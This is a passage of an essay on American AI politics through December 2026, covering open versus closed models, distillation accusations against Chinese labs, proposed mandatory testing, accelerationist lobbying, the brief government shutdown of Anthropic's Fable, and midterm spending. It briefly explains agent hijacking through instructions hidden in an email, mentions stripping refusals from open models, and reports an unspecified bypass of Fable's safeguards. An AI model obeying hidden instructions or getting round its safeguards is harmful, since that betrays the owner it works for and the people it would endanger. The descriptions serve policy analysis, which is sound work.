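Researchers with access to a model's weights learn things they could not learn through a company's website. AISI says some of its safety research requires the weights. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser on technology, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". CAISI could test GLM-5.2 on its own servers without asking Z.ai for anything.

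Whether finding a flaw makes anyone safer depends on who wants it fixed. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in an email, for example, and an AI agent that reads the email follows them against its owner's wishes. The owner wants that flaw fixed and will install a better version, so openness works much as it does for software. (In one test, none of 31 publicly known methods hijacked GLM-5.2.) But if the flaw is that a model will help its owner attack someone else, a malicious owner will keep the old version.

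Outsiders can also examine closed models if the developer gives them access. Google, Microsoft, xAI and other companies have agreed to give the US government early access to their most advanced models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models*. University researchers have no such agreement and need each company's permission.

### Closed models and concentrated power

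The letter's signatories warn that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure". An example came the month before, in June, when the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' use of its most advanced models. Security experts from companies including Adobe, Nvidia and Zoom protested that the order was harming efforts to protect the internet, according to The Independent's *Cyber security experts warn White House of 'dangerous' Anthropic ban* (2026). A government cannot do much to stop defenders around the world from using an open model they have already downloaded.

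Open weights do less to spread the power to make new models, but they protect people from losing access to the models they already have, which is valuable when a supplier or government may change its mind.

Amodei's greatest fear is a different concentration of power, in which an authoritarian government builds the most powerful AI and uses it to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. He argues that whether the government's models have open weights is irrelevant to this danger, because the most dangerous one might be trained in secret for the army and the security services.

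He is right that restricting open weights would do little about a secret programme. His remedies, keeping chips from China and stopping distillation, would probably lengthen the American lead, but he does not discuss how they would also leave the best models in the hands of a few American companies, including his own. Someone who fears the Chinese government more than those companies may reasonably accept this, but someone who fears any small group with overwhelming power would want to know what would limit the companies.

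### Distillation

The signatories also defended distillation as a common and legitimate way to improve and check models. They said the law should deal separately with "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models". This surprised Willison. OpenAI's signature is even more surprising, because the company had been warning officials about distillation.

In a joint cybersecurity advisory in September, the National Security Agency and two other American agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of copying American models on an industrial scale. The agencies alleged that the six companies had extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. According to the agencies, the companies hid their identities by sending requests through intermediaries and saved money by sharing premium subscriptions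 among teams of developers. The agencies said the companies also tried to collect the models' step-by-step reasoning, which is more useful than final answers for training another model.

Millions of exchanges could make a large difference, since DeepSeek needed fewer to improve its six small models. But the number of exchanges does not show how much of a model's ability came from copying. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy, but the companies have also published methods of their own that other developers now use.

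Michael Kratsios, a White House science adviser, has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder suggests that K3's weak hacking results support this. American models refuse many questions about hacking, so a model trained on their outputs would have fewer answers to learn from. The results are weak evidence, because a company that had paid little attention to hacking would get the same ones. Within three months, Moonshot's next model was far better at hacking.

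Whether what happened was legally theft is disputed. The agencies say that the companies broke the developers' terms of use and evaded limits on where customers may be located, which is clearly misconduct if true. Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, goes further and treats Chinese distillation as intellectual property theft. Closed developers are in an awkward position to complain of theft, because they trained their own models on many people's work without permission, but they can still enforce a contract.

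Advocates of open models fear that developers who copied nothing will also be accused of copying closed models. The fear is reasonable, because the public web is full of text written by closed models, and a developer that trained on it could find it hard to prove it had not copied them. Bulk accounts and disguised requests would be better evidence of copying than similarities between two models' answers.

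Distillation is a separate issue from open weights, because a company could distil an American model and keep the result closed. Amodei says this too, and he agrees with the signatories that the right response is laws and contracts aimed at the misconduct. The two sides disagree less about distillation than about anything else in the dispute.

### Whether testing would shut out small developers

Amodei wants independent evidence to settle the questions about hacking and biology, so he proposes that governments make developers test all sufficiently capable models before release. Zheng Ge told Beijing Cultural Review that such tests would cost a large laboratory almost nothing but would threaten the survival of universities, small companies and open-source groups. He compares the proposal to Britain's nineteenth-century Red Flag Act, which required someone to walk in front of each motor vehicle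 and, in his view, protected the horse-drawn carriage trade.

The tests can be inexpensive to run. One attempt at AISI's simulated attack on a company network costs an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, so ten attempts cost $460. AISI also gives each model five attempts at 70 smaller tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, which would cost at most about $400 at the same price per token. A university could afford both. The larger expenses are the experts who design the tests and interpret the results, and biological tests that involve people in laboratories. The biggest burden is the time a developer spends waiting for approval. If a government agency did the testing at public expense, as CAISI did for GLM-5.2, a small developer would mostly lose time.

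The industry proposals Amodei supports would also exempt most small developers, since they would cover only the most capable models and leave out those of start-ups and universities entirely. Zheng is wrong to claim that Anthropic never wants to restrain itself. The company endorsed a Massachusetts bill that would require independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months and let the state's attorney general sue companies that did not comply. OpenAI endorsed a version without those requirements.

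Keeping the exemption fair over time would be harder. If the training compute needed for a given capability keeps falling sixfold a year, the rate Epoch AI estimates, a model that costs $60 million to train today will cost $10 million in a year and less than $2 million in two. A law that sets a fixed level of capability will then eventually cover small companies and universities. Raising the level with the frontier would keep small developers exempt, but it would also exempt models as dangerous as those that once needed testing. A fixed level makes more sense for safety, because a virus designed with a model's help is just as deadly if the model was cheap to train, but the government should then pay for the tests.

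Modified models are another problem, because people publish thousands of altered versions of popular open models. Testing each one would shut out the developers Zheng wants to protect, but exempting all the versions would let anyone remove the safeguards after the original had passed. Testers can avoid both problems by examining the original in its most dangerous form, with its refusals removed and with extra training in the harmful skill. OpenAI did this before publishing gpt-oss, but CAISI did not do it with GLM-5.2.

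Open models would fail this test more often than closed ones. If two models were equally good at building attacks, the closed developer could pass by showing that its monitoring catches nearly all misuse, but the open developer would have no monitoring to show. Critics could call this a de facto ban on the most capable open models. The restriction would at least apply only to models shown to be dangerous, and the developer could still sell access, or publish the weights once equally capable models were public.

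A test in the United States alone would avoid little marginal risk, because American developers would hold back models while everyone continued to download Chinese ones. Amodei accepts that the Chinese government would have to take part, and thinks it might cooperate against biological weapons because a pandemic would threaten China too. Z.ai's two-week delay and Moonshot's reduction of its model's hacking ability suggest that Chinese developers will take some precautions without an American law, though so far they have chosen those precautions themselves.

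## Accelerationists in American politics

Accelerationists have spent years and a great deal of money trying to prevent rules like Amodei's mandatory tests. Their requests to American governments have hardly changed since 2024. They want no licences or compulsory tests for new models, no extra burdens on open weights, and one light federal law in place of state laws. They have got some of this, but the largest technology companies and many Republican politicians usually wanted it too, so accelerationists did not necessarily cause these results.

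### California's SB 1047

California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 operations to train. Their developers would have had to follow a written safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or damage of $500 million or more. The state attorney general could have sued developers who did not comply.

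One of the opponents' main arguments was that the bill would make it too risky to publish weights, because a developer cannot shut down copies that strangers have downloaded or stop them from removing the safeguards. Wiener amended the bill so that the duty to shut a model down would cover only copies under the developer's control, and anyone who spent more than $10 million on further training would become responsible for the result. But removing a model's safeguards costs far less than $10 million, so the original developer would still have had to show reasonable care. The burden would have been heavier for developers of open models than for sellers of closed ones.

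Andreessen Horowitz set up a campaign website and lobbied against the bill, and Garry Tan's Y Combinator organised a letter from start-up founders. Marc Andreessen had argued more generally in a post that March that "restricting AI means restricting math, software, and chips". Amodei answered months later that a brain is also just maths, according to Fortune (2024).

The legislature passed the bill by large majorities, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. His stated objection was that the bill covered only the largest models and could miss smaller ones that were just as dangerous. That is an argument for regulating more models, and it has little to do with open source. Google, Meta and OpenAI had opposed the bill, as had Nancy Pelosi and eight other California Democrats in Congress.

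Accelerationists probably made the veto easier by bringing in start-ups and academics who had no obvious reason to defend the biggest developers. But Newsom might well have vetoed the bill without them, because it had so many powerful opponents in his own state and party. The victory was also partial, since a year later he signed SB 53, another of Wiener's bills, which makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. It has no shutdown requirement and does not make developers liable for catastrophes.

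### Little Tech and Donald Trump

During the fight over SB 1047, Andreessen Horowitz's founders turned their complaint into a political programme. Andreessen and Horowitz (2024), in *The Little Tech Agenda*, called bad government policy the greatest threat to start-ups. They repeated Andreessen's complaint that large companies use regulation to shut out smaller rivals, and promised to judge politicians of either party solely by how they treated start-ups. Eleven days later they said on their podcast that they would back Donald Trump. They cited his positions on cryptocurrency and AI, and their dislike of a Democratic proposal to tax investment gains before investors sell. (Horowitz said in October that he would also give money to support Kamala Harris, a friend.)

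Accelerationists particularly disliked a 2023 order by President Biden that required anyone training a very large model to tell the government about it and share the results of safety tests. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, and three days later told officials to remove other obstacles to AI. Accelerationists deserve little credit for this, because Trump had promised in December 2023 to cancel the order, and the Republican platform repeated the promise a week before Andreessen and Horowitz endorsed him.

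They had more influence over who got jobs in Trump's administration. Trump made David Sacks, a venture capitalist, his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz, became a senior policy adviser on AI. Andreessen said in December 2024 that he had spent about half his time at Trump's Florida estate since the election, helping where he could. That month, Brice (2024) reported in *A16z’s Martin Casado says he doesn’t want to drive the AI regulation* that Casado, another of the firm's partners, no longer wished to lead the conversation on AI regulation.

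The administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. Dean Ball, who later joined OpenAI, helped write it. The plan called for faster permits for data centres and told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when deciding where to spend some federal money. It described the choice between open and closed models as "fundamentally up to the developer", but said the government should encourage open models because they help start-ups and researchers and might become a global standard. It also proposed giving start-ups and researchers easier access to computing power.

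This was close to what accelerationists had asked for, but it changed Biden's policy on open weights less than it seemed to. In July 2024 Biden's Commerce Department had concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights. DeepSeek's success in early 2025 then gave officials of any outlook a reason to want American open models. A Democratic administration would probably also have left open weights unrestricted, but kept the requirement to report safety tests.

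Nonzero's *Is Marc Andreessen just flat-out dumb?* described Washington's AI policy in late 2025 as "in the hands of accelerationists". This was true of several people in the White House but never of Congress.

### Preemption

Congress can pass a law that overrides state laws on the same subject, which lawyers call preemption. Companies have a respectable argument for it, since obeying fifty different sets of rules is expensive and hits small firms hardest. Critics reply that a federal law that removes state rules without adding any of its own leaves nobody in charge. The successive proposals have offered more and more federal regulation in exchange for the states' powers:

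| Date | Proposal | What states would lose | New federal rules | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–July 2025 | Clause in the House budget bill | Power to enforce most AI laws for ten years | None | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| December 2025 | Clause for the annual defence bill | Many of their AI laws | None agreed | Congress left it out |
| December 2025 | Executive order by Trump | Some federal money; the Justice Department would also sue them | None | Signed, but an order cannot repeal a state's law |
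| June 2026 | Draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan | Laws on AI development for three years | Audits of the biggest developers twice a year | House Democrats rejected it within hours |
| September 2026 | Draft by Senate negotiators | State AI laws | A duty of care, and power to block unsafe models | Not passed by early December |

Obernolte is a Republican and Trahan a Democrat, and their 269-page draft drew objections from both sides. A safety group complained that it did too little about "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that unions and consumer groups also objected. The Senate negotiators went further toward regulation. According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe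 models* (2026), their draft would let the government block unsafe models, a power that accelerationists had fought for years to deny it.

Accelerationists failed to get Congress to preempt state AI laws, even with rich allies in OpenAI, Google and Meta, which also wanted national rules. One governor's veto was enough to stop SB 1047, but preemption normally needs 60 votes in the Senate, and Republicans were divided. Senator Josh Hawley attacked unrestrained AI development, and Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, called preemption bad policy. The executive order of December 2025 might not have been issued without accelerationists in the White House. But it did not stop New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, from signing the RAISE Act later that month, after she had negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's SB 53.

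### The government switches off a model

In June 2026 the administration, which had promised to leave AI developers alone, forced Anthropic to withdraw its best models. The company had just released Claude Fable 5, a version of its Mythos 5 model with safeguards against misuse for hacking and for chemical and biological weapons. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not tell which customers were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone.

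Officials acted because somebody had found a way past Fable's safeguards. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* cites a Wall Street Journal report that they heard about it from Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, which is an investor in Anthropic. A White House official said that the government had first spent hours "begging" Anthropic to cooperate. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the method had revealed only a few minor flaws, which other public models could find too. Accelerationists had long accused Anthropic of wanting to slow AI down, but the company now made their argument, saying that the same standard, applied to everyone, would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

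Several of them defended the government. Sacks had left his White House post in March, according to RedState's *Trump Administration Slaps Export Controls on Anthropic's Two Newest AI Models* (2026), but he still seemed to speak for the government. In a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces on his blog, thezvi, Sacks argued that Anthropic had itself described Mythos as a cyberweapon, that officials had asked the company to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. He expected the order to end as soon as Anthropic fixed the problem.

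Andreessen's view is harder to establish. The Star's *US order cutting access to Anthropic's AI models sparks criticism* (2026) lists him with Sacks among Trump supporters who tried to defend the order. Ball accused him of calling Biden's reporting rule a mortal threat to American AI while cheering much harsher controls on a company he disliked. But the cryptocurrency news site Coinlive describes a post he made around the same time as ironic, mocking the supposed benefits of regulation without drawing a single conclusion.

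Sacks had a point that a company that warns the public about its own model should expect officials to worry when its safeguards fail. But the Commerce Department acted through a secret letter, without publishing a standard or warning customers. Sacks had warned about this sort of arbitrary power when Democrats held office. According to Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026), nobody had used export law in this way before. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it unsettled whether a company exports anything when its model answers a foreigner's question.

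Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson disagreed with Anthropic but criticised the order, consistent with their years of opposition to AI regulation. R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* quotes their warning that such actions "will make companies slow-walk new models". An accelerationist who supported the order needed a reason to treat Anthropic differently, and hostility to the company was an obvious one. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in March, after the company asked for limits on using its models in autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and Sacks had called the company "woke", according to Fortune (2026). Sacks denied that the earlier quarrel had anything to do with the order.

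The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after a review, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). Fable had been off the market for 18 days. The episode ended roughly as Sacks had predicted, through talks between Anthropic and officials, and there is no sign that accelerationists outside the government affected the timing.

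By then officials had also asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners, the first such request before a launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed and called the limited release voluntary, but said it did not like to launch models this way. The limits ended on 8 July. A White House official then denied that OpenAI had received a "green light", saying it had never needed one, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The request seems not to have started a quarrel among accelerationists like the one over Anthropic. Yet OpenAI had waited for officials before a full launch even though its president, Greg Brockman, was one of the largest donors to a campaign against AI regulation.

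Trump had signed an order earlier in June asking developers to share new models for a security review, which was formally voluntary. In Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking*, Ball compares what followed to a country barely regulating medicines and then, within weeks, banning one indefinitely over a side effect. The comparison suggests that the accelerationists' earlier success had a downside. They had helped prevent Congress and the states from creating a procedure for dangerous models, so officials had none to follow when they became alarmed.

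### Chinese open models

Accelerationists' clearest influence inside the government was over Chinese open models. During 2025 the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which would have cut off American access without a licence. Other officials drafted supply-chain rules, a public warning, and an order making American hosts of Chinese models liable for security breaches. Advisers who did not want regulation to stifle innovation stopped all of these plans, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), which names Krishnan as a leading voice among them. Its sources are anonymous, but later events fit their account. Krishnan left, and by July 2026 the plans were back. (Moonshot had also just released Kimi K3, which would have worried officials in any case.)

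Accelerationists disagreed on what to do. Sacks wrote on 19 July that the leading closed laboratories wanted the government "to eliminate their open-source competition". Verdon proposed a tariff on Chinese models. Andreessen Horowitz signed the July open letter in favour of open weights.

The administration settled on a distinction between releasing models openly and copying them. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that officials praised open models and accepted ordinary distillation, but that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese companies that secretly copied American models on a large scale. In August the White House agreed on a voluntary framework for testing new closed models. The framework left out open models, and Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that it was not to be interpreted as restricting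 them after release. Policy on Chinese models remained unsettled.

The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarises reporting by The New York Times, attributes the retreat mainly to large companies. Executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta feared that a ban would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic, and they organised against it through calls and private messages. Industry officials also doubted that Trump would do anything drastic before Xi Jinping's visit in September. A few accelerationist officials may have prevented restrictions in 2025, but in 2026 the companies and Xi's visit would probably have delayed a ban even without such officials.

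### Leading the Future

Accelerationists also tried to influence who was elected to the next Congress, mainly through Leading the Future, a network of super PACs. These are committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The network began in August 2025 with about $100 million. *AI Industry Picks up Crypto’s Big Money Playbook* (Moore, 2025) lists Andreessen Horowitz, Brockman, the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale, and the AI search company Perplexity among its backers. Andreessen and Horowitz each gave $25 million. Brockman and his wife, Anna, also gave $25 million, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the groups in AI politics. Although the campaign had roots in the Little Tech Agenda, it relied heavily on Brockman, the president of one of the world's largest AI companies.

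The network wanted a single federal law and light rules. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the network's plan to punish legislators who promoted state regulation. The network copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that had frightened many politicians in 2024, and the two shared a spokesman.

A rival network, Public First, wanted stronger safeguards. Gage reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to the network's non-profit arm. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the non-profit from spending its donations on election campaigns, though Amodei personally gave $1 million to the super PACs. Anthropic's donations could still free up money for campaigns, because a group that receives money for its other work can ask its remaining donors to pay for elections.

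The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator and co-author of the RAISE Act, who ran in the Democratic primary for a seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Despite his side's greater spending, Bores came second to Micah Lasher in June. Both candidates were Democrats, so the national mood cannot explain the result, which makes the primary a better test of money's influence than most races in November. Lasher had once worked for the district's retiring congressman. He also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future did not get a member of Congress who shared its views, though its spending may have frightened other legislators. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future, OpenAI-Linked Super PAC Network, Held Back* (2026) quotes Bores as saying that the spending mostly "served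 to elevate the issue of AI".

Leading the Future was much more cautious after that. It spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. A group that backs 20 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning can expect about 19 wins even if its spending has no effect. According to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites and 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

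### The November results

Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that pro-acceleration groups struggled to turn their spending into victories. By Gage's count, Leading the Future entered three competitive general-election races and lost them all. Its largest bet was on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". Alliance for a Better Future, an allied conservative group, supported Republican Senate candidates in Maine, Michigan and Iowa, who also lost.

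Most of these losing candidates were Republicans, and Democrats gained more than 40 seats in the House, so the losses do not show that voters punished accelerationism. Public First supported candidates of both parties for the same reason, yet its Democrats won and nearly all its Republicans lost. In Florida's 25th district, Leading the Future backed Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat, who defeated a Republican backed by Public First. The results followed party lines too closely for views on AI or money from AI companies to have decided these races.

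A group called Tomorrow Together opposed six candidates, and all six lost. Gage warns against treating this as proof that attacking the AI industry works, because most of the targets were Republicans in a bad year for Republicans. To measure the effect of spending, a researcher would need to compare the six with similar candidates whom nobody had targeted.

The published totals do not match:

| Who counted | What they counted | Total |
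|---|---|---|
| Tech Influence Watch, run by White | AI super PACs in 68 House and Senate races | $79 million |
| Gage, using a tracker by the publication Transformer | Direct spending for or against candidates in federal records up to 6 November | $72.3 million |
| Sledge | The two biggest networks, primaries only | $50.7 million |
| White | AI and cryptocurrency together | $250 million |

The largest figure is mostly cryptocurrency money. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, puts that industry's share at $170 million, which leaves about $80 million for AI, close to the figure in the first row. Other differences come from when the money was counted, whether primaries were included, and which groups were classed as AI groups. Estimates for a single race also vary. Gage found $3.2 million of support for Graham in federal records and $4.8 million in press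 reports, while White reports nearly $4.1 million, including the primary runoff.

Some money is also hard to trace. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future started with about $100 million and finished with just over $20 million, yet Gage's total for its whole side is $27.9 million. Staff, general advertising and state campaigns may account for part of the gap. Bot Mutiny, summarising Sledge, reports that the network also sent more than $30 million through new companies in Delaware, and that a watchdog believes this broke disclosure rules.

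By Gage's figures, groups that wanted stronger rules or opposed the industry spent $44.4 million, well over 1.5 times what the accelerationist side spent, so accelerationists did not simply lose to opponents with less money. In October Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future says it is already preparing for 2028.

### What the public thinks about the pace of AI

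Polls show little public support for accelerationism. In a July 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours regulation, 72% of American voters preferred to slow AI down and 8% preferred to speed it up. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 80% of respondents wanted the government to keep rules for safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, while 9% preferred speed. The wording of both questions probably increased the share of cautious answers, since few people will say they are against safety, but wording alone seems unlikely to explain margins this large.

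For years, though, few people voted on the issue, so politicians could ignore them. That may have changed in 2026. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a major or crucial factor in their choice. Because the question combines AI with data centres, it may count people who worry about electricity bills or noise but have no opinion on superintelligence. The same concerns may also explain votes on the 41 local measures on data centres, of which the industry lost 40. In *A generative election*, Merchant (2026), a critic of the industry, quotes a report that Democrats ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres in more than 130 races for Congress and governor.

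Local opposition to data centres could still slow AI more than anything Congress has considered, because developers cannot train larger models without somewhere to put the chips. According to Moore, an accelerationist group backed by Andreessen and Brockman said in September that it had $50 million for campaigns in favour of data centres, beginning in three battleground states.

### The law in December 2026

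Congress has not passed a general law on frontier models. Developers deal with the federal government through voluntary agreements: the June order on security reviews, the August framework and the White House accord that six companies signed in September. The Commerce Department also claims the power it used against Anthropic and could use it again.

State law is stricter. California has required large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require them to report such incidents within 72 hours. Accelerationists did not stop the states from regulating, though they can reasonably say that both laws are milder than SB 1047.

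Members of Congress had become more willing to act even before the election, although McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, expected slow progress. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the states' differing laws will survive the change of majority, but a federal standard and tougher oversight are now possible. Trump can still veto any bill. San Francisco's voters elected Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and had Public First's support, to succeed Nancy Pelosi in January.
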